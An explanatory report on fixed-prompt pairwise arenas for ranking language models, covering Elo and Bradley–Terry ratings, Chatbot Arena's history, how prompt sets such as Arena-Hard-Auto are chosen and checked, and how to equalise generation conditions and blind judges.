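# Fixed-prompt pairwise arenas for evaluating language models

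## What a fixed-prompt pairwise arena is

A fixed-prompt pairwise arena is a way to rank language models. The people who run it choose a set of prompts in advance and give that set to every model. A judge reads two models' answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one. A formula then turns thousands of these choices into a ranking.

### One comparison from start to finish

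*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints one comparison in full. The prompt is a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, with a follow-up request for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta with no training in conversation, answers under the label "Assistant A". Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on chats, answers under the label "Assistant B". Assistant A mostly repeats that the money supply increases, while Assistant B writes a few sentences each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, prefers B as more helpful, relevant and detailed.

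B's answer mistakenly warns that mortgage rates may go up when the Fed buys bonds, whereas such purchases normally push rates down. GPT-4 still called the answer accurate. But as the judge, it only had to decide which answer was better, and its verdict on that is hard to fault.

What does one verdict do to a ranking? The same two models had ratings on a public leaderboard that spring, which Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published: 1169 for Vicuna and 932 for LLaMA. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

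expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A gap of 237 points gives Vicuna an expected score of about 0.80. After the comparison, its rating changes by a chosen step size times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win) and the expected one. With a step size of 10, Vicuna's win raises its rating by 2 points and lowers LLaMA's by 2. If LLaMA had won, the ratings would have moved by 8 points, because that result is further from the expected score. Instead of updating ratings after each vote, most arenas now fit all the votes at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and uses the same curve. Chatbot Arena switched in December 2023, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives more stable ratings as a reason.

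This report calls the preset prompts the *prompt set*. *Prompt coverage* is how well they represent the uses someone wants to draw a conclusion about. A *verdict* is one judgment on one pair of responses, which can be that the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. A *model judge* is a language model that gives verdicts in place of a person. A model's *win rate* is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie usually counted as half a win. On the *Elo scale*, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, a 100-point lead means a win rate of about 64%, and a 30-point lead means a win rate of only about 54%.

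### The open arena

Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking built on comparisons, is an *open arena*, meaning that its visitors write the prompts. LMSYS, a research collective with roots at UC Berkeley, launched it in April 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side with the names hidden. The visitor can vote for one, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they can pick a winner. The site shows the names only after the vote. A keyword filter removes conversations that mention a model's name or maker.

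The first leaderboard had nine models and 4,700 votes. By January 2024 the arena had more than 50 models and about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The site moved to lmarena.ai in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and shortened its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. Constantin (*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026) put the total at more than 10 million votes and annualised revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million.

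The procedure has barely changed. In Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), last updated in November, users still enter a prompt, get two anonymous answers, vote, and then see the models' names. After each vote, they get a new pair of models. Arena's *FAQ* adds that only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, to appear on the leaderboard.

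### What fixing the prompts adds

In both designs, the two models in a comparison answer the same prompt. The designs differ in whether other comparisons reuse that prompt. In an open arena, one pair of models might get a database query and the next pair a request for a poem, and users are unlikely to enter either prompt again. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page, which charts 128,287 items of open-arena data, warns that prompts are "almost never reused across pairs". Two models that were never compared directly will therefore have answered almost none of the same prompts.

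A model's lead depends heavily on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics on their site and compared a version of GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations, which correspond to Elo leads of nearly 600 points and about 23. These figures are rough because each topic had only 30 prompts, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is closely related to one of the contestants, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be noise.

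An open arena can partly even out the questions its models get by pairing the models at random. Over thousands of votes, each model should then get much the same mix. This works within a given month, but less well between a model that collected its votes in 2024 and one that arrived in 2026, because visitors and their questions change. Random pairing also doesn't help with subjects that visitors seldom raise. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image and video models, points out that the mix of submitted prompts can hide systematic weaknesses.

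With a fixed prompt set, every model answers every prompt, so a difference in rank cannot come from models answering different prompts. It can still come from chance or the judge's tastes. To get the full benefit, the organisers also have to spread the comparisons evenly. *Imagen 3* (2024) describes how Google did this when it tested an image generator against its rivals. Human judges compared every pair of models, and each pair got 2,500 ratings, divided uniformly over the prompts. That is about 15 ratings per prompt on a set of 170 prompts, and between one and two on a set of 1,600.

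Fixing the prompts has drawbacks. Chiang and colleagues argue that any static test becomes unreliable as its questions enter training data, whereas an open arena gets new questions every day. The judge in a fixed-prompt arena also has to guess what someone else wanted from a request, while a visitor to Arena wrote the question and presumably knows what they wanted.

Whoever chooses the prompts can affect the ranking. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, runs a fixed-prompt arena for images called AI Arena, with people as judges. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba curated about 5,000 prompts covering a range of subjects, styles and camera perspectives, and invited more than 200 evaluators from various professions before opening the site to everyone. Each of the six models in the first ranking took part in at least 10,000 comparisons, or about two per prompt.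 Alibaba's own Qwen-Image came third, 30 points behind the leader from Google. But Alibaba had left out prompts that called for Chinese text in the picture, because most of the closed competitors could not produce it reliably. That decision was fair-minded, and it probably lowered Qwen-Image's score, since the model came first in the report's separate tests of Chinese lettering. A user who makes posters in Chinese would have wanted those prompts included. Every model would still have faced the same prompts, but the ranking might well have been different.

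### Why compare answers at all

An arena is unnecessary when a question has a known right answer. NVIDIA advises users of its arena software to collect comparisons for subjective judgments and to use an ordinary metric when there is a truth to score against. The Imagen 3 study used both methods. For prompts that asked for a certain number of objects, the testers had people count the objects in each picture instead of comparing pictures.

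Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program cannot easily grade a travel blog post, and measures that count words shared with a reference answer do poorly on open-ended questions. Human judges can score answers out of ten, but different people give different scores to answers they think are equally good. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they saw no way to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Language models used as judges have a similar problem. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues expect absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when a different model is the judge.

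The drawback is the number of pairs. Ten models make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, and each pair needs verdicts on many prompts. In practice, a sample of the pairs is often enough.

A more serious worry is that judges reward whatever looks good. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on questions with answer keys. They took five established benchmarks, removed the answer options from the multiple-choice ones, and showed pairs of answers to a fairly small model judge, gpt-oss-20b. Without seeing the key, the judge had to pick the answer it was more confident was correct. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with the ranking by true accuracy. On four of the five benchmarks, the two rankings ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the figure was about 20%, but it was 38% when the same judge marked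 each answer right or wrong on its own. These results are encouraging, though the study kept only models at least one percentage point apart in accuracy, and models on leaderboards are often closer than that.

Even a perfect ordering doesn't show how good the answers are. A judge who has to choose between two bad answers will choose one, and that win counts as much as any other. In Remeli and Hardt's data, almost 60% of comparisons were between two correct answers or two incorrect ones. The Bradley–Terry model can't recover absolute quality because it uses only the differences between strengths, so adding 200 points to every model leaves every predicted win rate the same. Ten very bad models and ten excellent ones could produce identical tables. Arena has a "both are bad" button, but a calculation that uses only wins, losses and ties can't represent that judgment. It also ignores the size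 of a preference, because a strong preference and a very slight one each count as one win.

### From translation contests to office work

The method is older than chatbots. Machine translation researchers had been holding yearly contests for most of a decade when Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2014) reported on theirs in *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*. Teams from 23 institutions translated the same news stories. Judges saw a sentence, a reference translation by a human, and the output of five anonymous systems in random order. They ranked the five outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers broke each ranking into ten pairwise verdicts, discarding the size of the differences in rank, and collected about 329,000 verdicts in total. The contest already had nearly every feature of a present-day arena. However, the judges were mostly contestants,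 since each team owed a quota of judging for every system it entered, and the human translation gave them something close to a correct answer.

Chatbot evaluations had no answer key and, at first, few human judges. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (March 2023) used GPT-4 to write questions in eight categories, kept ten per category, and had GPT-4 rate five chatbots' answers. It called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". Largely the same team released Chatbot Arena within weeks, followed by MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions written by hand. Later prompt sets such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto were used with a model judge to try to reproduce Chatbot Arena's ranking without human voters.

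Judges in early arenas compared translations of single sentences. Since 2025 the prompts have grown into professional tasks, and judges may have to compare whole folders of spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations, and the testing company Artificial Analysis runs an arena on them called GDPval-AA. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets tools for running code and searching the web and hands in finished files, and one of three model judges blindly picks the better of two submissions. The company's AA-Briefcase uses tasks from simulated projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of source files. It combines comparisons with a rubric, a list of specific requirements to check in each submission.

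The table lists the main examples from this history with the two image arenas, and Arena itself for contrast.

| Arena | Who judges | How many prompts | Are the prompts public? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation contest, 2014 | Researchers, mostly from the competing teams | About 3,000 sentences for most language pairs | Yes | Bojar and colleagues |
| MT-Bench, 2023 | GPT-4, checked against people | 80 two-part questions | Yes | Zheng and colleagues |
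| Imagen 3 tests (images), 2024 | People | Five sets, including ones of 1,600, 200 and 170 | Yes, for those three | *Imagen 3* |
| AI Arena (images), 2025 | More than 200 invited evaluators, then anyone | About 5,000 | Voters see them one at a time | *Qwen-Image Technical Report* |
| GDPval-AA v2.1, 2026 | One of three model judges | 220 tasks | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, 2026 | One of three model judges, plus a rubric | 91 tasks | An example set is | Artificial Analysis |
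| Arena (open), since 2023 | Visitors | No preset prompts | Some, in periodic releases | Arena |

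## Choosing the prompts

The arenas described so far use between 80 and about 5,000 prompts. Anyone building a new one has to decide what the ranking is for, where to get prompts, which to keep, how many to use and when to replace them. The purpose comes first, because the mix of prompts can change which model wins.

### Deciding what the ranking is for

Take an invented model that wins 80% of its comparisons on coding prompts and 30% on writing prompts. If coding makes up 70% of the prompt set, the model's overall win rate is

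0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

If coding makes up 30% of the set, the same answers and the same verdicts give

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%

On the Elo scale, the model would lead a typical opponent by about 108 points in the first case and trail by about 35 in the second. It scores above 50% whenever coding prompts make up more than 40% of the set. A software company and a publisher could therefore each run a careful arena and correctly choose different models.

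Organisers can reduce the problem by publishing a win rate for each category next to the overall figure, so that readers can apply their own weights. Someone still has to choose the categories, and each one needs enough prompts to make its win rate reliable.

### Where prompts come from

Logs of real conversations are the obvious source. They contain typos, missing details and odd combinations of requests that are hard to invent, but also many prompts that are little use for evaluation. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) report that many first-time visitors to their site just typed a greeting such as "hello". They limited each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts, mostly greetings in various languages, to 25 occurrences, which removed 8.6% of the site's votes.

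A log also reflects the people who used that particular service. This is a limitation for a public ranking, but it helps a company choosing a model for its own staff, and the company's own log is probably its best source of prompts.

Experts can write prompts that no log contains, such as the professional tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, but their time is expensive. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPQA, a set of about 500 difficult multiple-choice science questions, cost over $120,000 to create. Experts may also write what they think people ought to ask rather than what they do ask.

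Templates are the easiest source of prompts. The organiser writes a sentence with gaps, such as "Write a [length] [type of document] for [reader]", and a program fills them in. The organiser can then control the mix of prompts exactly, and can easily change one feature of a request while keeping the others fixed. But a thousand prompts from ten templates may test little more than ten prompts would.

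### The Arena-Hard-Auto pipeline

Arena-Hard-Auto is the best-documented attempt to turn a log into a prompt set. LMSYS announced it in April 2024, and Li and colleagues later described the software behind it, which they call BenchBuilder. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and ended with 500:

1. They removed duplicates, conversations with more than one user message, and everything not in English.
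2. An OpenAI model converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering program then grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The prompt's score is the number of qualities it has, from 0 to 7.
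4. They discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics whose average was below 5. More than 500 topics survived.
5. They picked 250 of those topics at random and drew two prompts from each.

Arena's own account of the first version gives a stricter rule for the topics, an average of at least 6. At the prices of the time, labeling all 200,000 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo cost about $500, and Meta's Llama-3-70B could do it for about $45 with similar results. On a sample of 200 prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's labels matched the majority view of three other models 85.6% of the time.

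Drawing two prompts from every topic keeps popular topics from dominating the set. But the set then doesn't reflect how often visitors asked about each topic, since a topic with thousands of prompts contributes as many as one with a few dozen.

The quality filter changes the mix much more. Li, Chiang and Dunlap applied the same seven criteria to over a million prompts from the site, this time with Llama-3-70B as the labeller, and published examples:

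| Prompt | Qualities found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | None | 0 |
| "what is cake" | Real-world application | 1 |
| Begin a short story about a man with an iPhone who lands in 1930s America | Specificity, creativity, real-world application | 3 |
| Give an exact recipe for a nutrient solution for growing lettuce at home | All but creativity | 6 |
| Write a Python script in which each pair of lines rhymes when read aloud | All seven | 7 |

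About 20% of the prompts scored 6 or more. To reach the threshold of 6, a prompt can lack only one quality. The short-story prompt lacks four: domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving and technical accuracy. Most requests for fiction would fail for the same reason, even if they clearly showed which model writes better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects, and this example suggests that they almost inevitably do.

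The filter finds prompts on which models differ, rather than prompts like "hello" that nearly any model can answer. Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each score and compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat, using GPT-4-Turbo as judge. GPT-4's win rate rose with the score, and two other pairs of models showed a similar trend.

### Separability and agreement

Li and colleagues proposed two tests of a finished prompt set. One is *separability*, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. To compute the intervals, they resampled the verdicts at random 100 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every model's score each time. A model's confidence interval covers the middle 95% of its scores.

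*Agreement* compares the prompt set's ranking with a reference ranking, here Chatbot Arena's English leaderboard. A pair of models scores +1 if both rankings separate it and put the same model ahead, −1 if both separate it and disagree, and 0 if the prompt set cannot separate it. The agreement score is the average of these values. In Arena's account, the average covers only pairs that the reference can separate. Li and colleagues describe an average over all pairs, but they cannot have calculated their result that way, because Chatbot Arena separated only 85.8% of the pairs, which would cap the score below the 90.9% they report.

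Their results from 2024 cover 20 models, or 190 pairs. The table also gives the ordinary rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ignores confidence intervals. The last two rows come from a second experiment that used prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

| Prompt set | Prompts per model | Separability | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
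| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | 87.4% | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| MT-Bench | 160 | 22.6% | 26.6% | 89.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 800 | 83.2% | 82.5% | 91.9% |
| WildChat prompts chosen by BenchBuilder | 250 | 86.7% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| WildChat prompts chosen at random | 250 | 75.6% | 36.4% | 45.5% |

Arena-Hard-Auto separated 166 of the 190 model pairs, and MT-Bench separated 43. MT-Bench still put the models in mostly the right order, with a rank correlation nearly as high as Arena-Hard-Auto's. Its agreement was only 26.6% because its margins of error were so wide that most pairs scored zero. Prompt selection doesn't fully explain the wide margins, since MT-Bench also has fewer prompts and its judge normally scores answers one at a time.

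The WildChat experiment is better evidence for the selection method because both sets had 250 prompts and the same judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Selection raised separability by 11 percentage points and agreement with Chatbot Arena by 52. The random prompts still separated three-quarters of the pairs, so a fair number of those pairs must have been confidently ranked in the opposite order from Chatbot Arena's. This is odd because a random sample is closer to what people asked. The experiment doesn't show why it happened, but GPT-4-Turbo and human voters may prefer different things when a prompt is easy.

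Choosing prompts for separability alone can also narrow the range of skills an arena tests. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated an arena in which each model had a level for each of several skills and each prompt called for a mix of them. At every step they added the model that would get the highest Elo rating and whichever of 64 candidate prompts best separated the existing models. Across 32 trials, both models and prompts concentrated on fewer skills over time. A skill on which models already differ separates them best, so the next prompt tests it again and developers keep working on it. Real developers have goals besides their rating, but an organiser who keeps only the prompts that best separate models is following the simulation's rule for choosing prompts.

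### Checking one arena against another

Agreement with Chatbot Arena is useful to someone who wants a cheap forecast of a model's position there. Arena gives this as its reason for treating the site's ranking as "ground truth". Many readers instead want to know which model is better, and for them the check is circular. If voters on the open arena reward the wrong things, a prompt set will score well by reproducing their mistake.

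The validity of that ranking is disputed. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used public leaderboard data to show that a company could raise its model's rank by submitting prompts that favour it, voting strategically, or entering irrelevant models. The two rankings also share a source, because Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts came from Chatbot Arena's visitors. Taking prompts from WildChat avoids this overlap, but Li and colleagues still used Chatbot Arena to evaluate the result.

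GPT-4-Turbo introduces a smaller circularity because it selected the prompts, judged the answers, and was also one of the contestants. Arena acknowledges that language models could bias the prompt selection.

An organiser can avoid this circularity by checking the ranking against evidence independent of the open arena. The most direct evidence would be judgments from the people who will use the models, on a sample of their own requests. For subjects with answer keys, an accuracy test also works.

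### What people ask chatbots

Judging how well a prompt set covers real use requires data on how people use models, and much more of this data has become available since 2025. Arena describes the first Arena-Hard-Auto as "mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving queries". OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which covers ChatGPT accounts managed by individuals rather than organisations, reports that the leading uses are practical guidance, writing and looking for information. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classified the Australian conversations in WildChat by topic and found that 9% were for technical help and 33% were for writing.

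That makes Arena-Hard-Auto look very lopsided, though the OpenAI data probably exaggerate the contrast. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and notes that it therefore likely underrepresents technical work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says Codex is probably drawing such work away from the chat window. An arena meant for programmers should therefore contain plenty of code, but it is less clear whether it should contain the kind of coding questions people typed into a chatbot in 2024.

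The Australian study also shows how much a public log can differ from general use. Practical guidance made up 14.7% of its conversations, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global figures. The difference may be due more to who used WildChat's free chatbot, and when, than to Australia. Either way, an organiser who sampled WildChat at random would get about half as many requests for practical guidance as in a sample that matched the global figures.

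An arena also needs different prompts for work and personal use. *From asking to doing* reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of four countries, found that personal use made up 55% of conversations in Nigeria and Pakistan, 61.5% in India and 63.7% in Brazil. Writing was the largest category of work use in all four. Health and wellness came up in personal conversations in every country, but other subjects varied: creative writing and current affairs in Nigeria, religious questions and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil.

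**Languages.** More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The first Arena-Hard-Auto has no prompts in any of these languages. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to their own limited language skills, which is reasonable because someone has to check the prompts. Translating an English set would be quick and would show how well models write Urdu, but it would not add the questions about religion that people in Pakistan ask.

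**Long conversations.** Many requests make sense only after earlier ones, such as "make it shorter" or "no, the other file". Li and colleagues removed every conversation with more than one user message, and list this as a limitation. Fixed prompts work badly for conversations because the organiser has to write the second message before seeing the model's first reply. MT-Bench avoids this problem by using follow-up questions that suit almost any reply. An organiser can also give every model the same half-finished conversation and compare only the next answer, which keeps the contest fair but barely tests how a model would have steered the conversation itself.

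**Files and images.** According to OpenAI's August figures, multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, accounts for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages and is growing faster than any other use. In Brazil and Colombia it exceeds 10%. A set of text prompts leaves out these uses, along with office work that involves spreadsheets, slide decks and source folders. Including them means supplying files with the prompts and finding judges who can open and compare the results, so each task takes far more work than a text prompt.

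### How much the ranking changes with the prompt

Coverage matters because different models win on different prompts. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. Instead of fitting one Bradley–Terry strength per model, they trained language models to read a prompt and predict every contestant's strength on it. They trained on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 130 models and tested the predictions on 41,507 held-out votes. The average leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than guessing, and prompt-specific strengths improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin.

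The differences between subjects are roughly what a regular user of these models would expect. By their estimates, OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained for reasoning, was much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story. The larger o1 was far ahead of the small GPT-4o-mini on mathematical prompts and about level with it on some creative ones.

They also entered Chatbot Arena with a router, a system that sends each prompt to whichever of 34 models should do best on it. It mostly sent mathematics to o1 and creative requests to Google's Gemini-exp-1206. In January 2025 their best router took first place with 1389 points, 25 more than Gemini-exp-1206, the best single model available to it. This overall lead was modest, but it grew to 51 points when they compared each system's worst category.

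An organiser can use the method to test coverage without collecting new votes. They can feed in the prompts that a company's staff type, average the predictions, and compare the resulting ranking with the arena's. In two tests, on Chinese prompts and on mathematics, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from actual votes. The predictions still reflect the preferences of Chatbot Arena's voters, and they cover only models that already have votes.

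One advantage of a fixed set is that its organiser can add prompts on topics that visitors to an open arena rarely ask about. For example, only 0.6% of questions in the open arena are about SQL, the database language. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the open arena would have to collect around a million votes in total to produce one.

### Near-duplicate prompts

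Prompts usually count equally, so including three versions of a question triples its weight. Liu and colleagues tested how much such duplication can change a ranking. They used the 500 Arena-Hard-Auto prompts and answers from 17 models, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also a contestant and initially ranked first, perhaps partly because of self-preference. They then added copies of prompts on which it did badly, and with 250 copies in the set it fell well down the Elo ranking.

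Suppose a model wins 60% of 500 prompts but only 10% of 250 added copies. Its win rate falls to 43% (325 of 750), although we have learned nothing new about it. Liu and colleagues chose their copies to hurt one model, and accidental repetition should have a smaller effect. But a log full of students' homework or a set built from a few templates could unintentionally bias the results in one direction for months.

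Liu and colleagues propose changing the calculation by treating the evaluation as a game with three players. One picks a prompt and scores when it separates two models, and the other two pick models and try to win. At the game's equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its choices, prompts get different weights, and identical prompts share the weight that one of them would have had. Under this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even with 500 copies added. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though near-copies changed the ranking gradually. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) develops a related method with the same protection.

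These weights are harder to explain to readers than a win rate, and they deliberately depart from how often people ask each question. Most organisers will find it simpler to remove the copies beforehand. Exact copies are easy to find, and for the rest, embeddings like those in BenchBuilder can flag prompts that lie very close together so that a person can decide which to keep. Some repetition should stay if it reflects actual use. For example, a help desk that gets the same question about passwords all day has good reason to weight it heavily.

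### How many prompts

Li and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred well-chosen prompts can separate most models in a group of varying ability. Their 250 selected WildChat prompts separated 86.7% of pairs, almost as many as Arena-Hard-Auto's 500 prompts did. Adding more prompts improves precision slowly, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many. Nearly equal models may remain inseparable with any practical number of prompts.

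The number of prompts should depend on the smallest category the organiser wants to draw conclusions about. Arena-Hard-Auto has two prompts per topic, which supports an overall ranking but no conclusions about individual topics. An arena that reports separately on coding, writing, health and translation needs a few hundred prompts for each. If the budget covers only 500 prompts in total, it is better to report fewer categories.

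### When a set wears out

Arena-Hard-Auto compares every model with one baseline model, originally a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. A score of 50 means a model is level with the baseline. On the November 2024 leaderboard, preserved on Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, o1-mini scored 92.0 and o1-preview scored 90.4. When most strong models beat the baseline nearly every time, their scores bunch up under 100 and the prompt set can no longer rank them well.

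When two models both beat the baseline on almost every prompt, comparing their win rates is a poor way to detect even a large difference between them. If one model wins on 95% of 500 prompts and the other on 98%, their results differ by only 15 prompts, and a few mistakes by the judge could hide the difference. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, those win rates imply that the second model would beat the first about 72% of the time in a direct comparison.

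Recording the size of each win helps distinguish strong models for a while. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page has GPT-4's verdicts for 72 models on all 500 prompts, and o1-mini's average there is 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of its wins were evidently narrow, which leaves some room for a better model to score higher.

The next remedy is a stronger baseline. Version 2 of Arena-Hard-Auto uses OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025 as its baseline and has 750 prompts instead of 500, according to a project page on GitHub. It also reports creative writing separately, which fills part of the gap left by the seven qualities. In September 2025, Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a tracker of benchmark results, listed DeepSeek R1 at the top with 57.4. By mid-2026 the best result it listed was 85.9, and 90.8 for creative writing. Such trackers gather scores from separate studies,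 which may not have used the same judge, but most of the new version's room for higher scores seems to have gone within about a year.

Changing the baseline works only while strong models still give noticeably different answers to the prompts. Once their answers to a prompt are all about equally good, a better baseline produces ties, and the prompt has to be replaced. A table of verdicts for every model on every prompt shows which prompts have reached that point. The replacements should come from the same categories in the same proportions, or the set will drift towards whatever subject distinguishes models that year.

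A prompt set also becomes less useful when its prompts leak into training data, so some organisers keep theirs secret. Even without leaks, a set can go out of date as people's requests change. When a set is replaced, scores from the old and new sets are not comparable. Running a handful of models on both sets for one round shows how much of any movement in the ranking comes from the new prompts.

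## Producing the answers and pairing them

Once the prompts are settled, every model answers them, and the organiser decides which answers a judge will see side by side. Both steps can affect the ranking.

### Equal conditions

For a short text prompt, equal conditions mean the same wording, the same standing instructions and the same limit on length. Tasks that involve files require many more conditions to be equal. In GDPval-AA, the arena built on OpenAI's professional tasks, Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same harness, a program that carries messages between a model and its tools. Each task starts in a fresh sandbox, an isolated computer that already holds the task's files and a long list of software in fixed versions. Every model gets tools for code and search, and models that can process images also get one for viewing them. Each model has 250 turns to finish, where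 a turn is one message plus any tool calls in it.

The instructions tell the model that it can't talk to the user and should make reasonable assumptions instead. Without that line, a model might stop to ask a question and submit no answer. The line also prevents the arena from rewarding a good question, even though many users would appreciate one.

Some settings are better left different between models, such as temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. A temperature that suits one model may hurt another. Artificial Analysis uses 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, unless the developer recommends something else. It also lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow, and normally limits other models to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words). A sensible rule is to give each model the settings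 a well-informed customer would use, and to publish them.

The amount of reasoning can matter more than the choice of model. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a rating of 1838 at its "max" reasoning setting and 1742 at "xhigh". That 96-point gap is more than twice the gap between first and sixth place. Each entry is for a model at one setting, so someone who plans to run the model at a cheaper setting needs the entry for that setting.

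Equal limits also don't produce equal spending. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $3.25 per task across the tests in its main index, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. An organiser could cap the cost per task, but that would penalise models that only do good work at a higher cost. Publishing the cost next to the rating, as the GDPval-AA leaderboard does, lets readers weigh the two themselves.

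The rules also have to cover failures. If a request fails because a developer's server is down, it should be retried, and Artificial Analysis repeats a failed request up to 30 times before someone reviews it. If the model produces a broken file, it should lose, because a customer would have nothing to use. Dropping the failed prompts instead would reward a model for failing on the hardest ones. In Code2Video-AA, an Artificial Analysis arena where models write short videos as code, a video that fails to render loses to any video that renders, and two failures tie.

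### One attempt per prompt

The same model can write a good report on one run and a poor one on the next. Suppose it has an 80% chance of producing a usable file on any task. Over 220 tasks it should produce 176, with a standard deviation of

√(220 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 5.9

About 95% of runs would therefore produce between 164 and 188 usable files. If usable files win 60% of their comparisons and unusable ones always lose, the same model's win rate would be 45% at the low end of that range and 51% at the high end, a difference of about 46 Elo points.

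If a model happens to produce a worse file than usual, collecting more verdicts on that file doesn't help, because every judge will see the same mistakes. A narrow margin of error can hide this problem. Artificial Analysis notes that its confidence intervals for Code2Video-AA leave out variation across repeated runs.

The remedy is to collect more answers, either to new prompts or to the same ones. With *n* prompts and *k* attempts at each, and enough verdicts that the judges' own noise hardly matters, the variance of a model's average win rate is

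B/n + W/(nk)

B is how much the model's win rate varies from one prompt to another, and W is how much it varies between attempts at the same prompt. For a fixed number of answers, *nk*, the W term stays the same and the B term is smallest when *k* is 1, so money is better spent on new prompts than on repeated attempts. But GDPval has only 220 public tasks and an expert has to write any new ones, so an arena built on it can further reduce the effect of luck only by repeating tasks.

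Repeats are expensive when each answer is a long piece of work. If each GDPval task cost the $3.25 mentioned above, one run of the whole set would cost $715 per model, and five runs would cost $3,575. That is probably why Artificial Analysis runs each model only once in its arenas. It does pay for five runs on AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data questions with answer keys, where the main score counts only the questions a model gets right every time. A single run can't show whether a model is always decent or alternates between excellent and useless, which would matter a lot to an office.

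Every model must get the same number of attempts at each prompt. If half of a model's answers to a prompt are good, the chance of at least one good answer in four attempts is 94%. A developer who submitted the best of four would therefore make the model seem much better than it is for customers.

### Hiding names and sides

Judges should not know which model wrote which answer. A fixed-prompt arena stores its answers before judging starts, so the organiser has time to check them for clues. A chatbot may mention its developer in the text, and a document can carry a name in its title or hidden author field. The public GDPval-AA page shows a sample submission as "Claude Fable 5.pdf", which is fine for visitors but would reveal the model to a judge. Style is harder to hide. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may recognise how it writes, and a model judge may favour answers that resemble its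 own.

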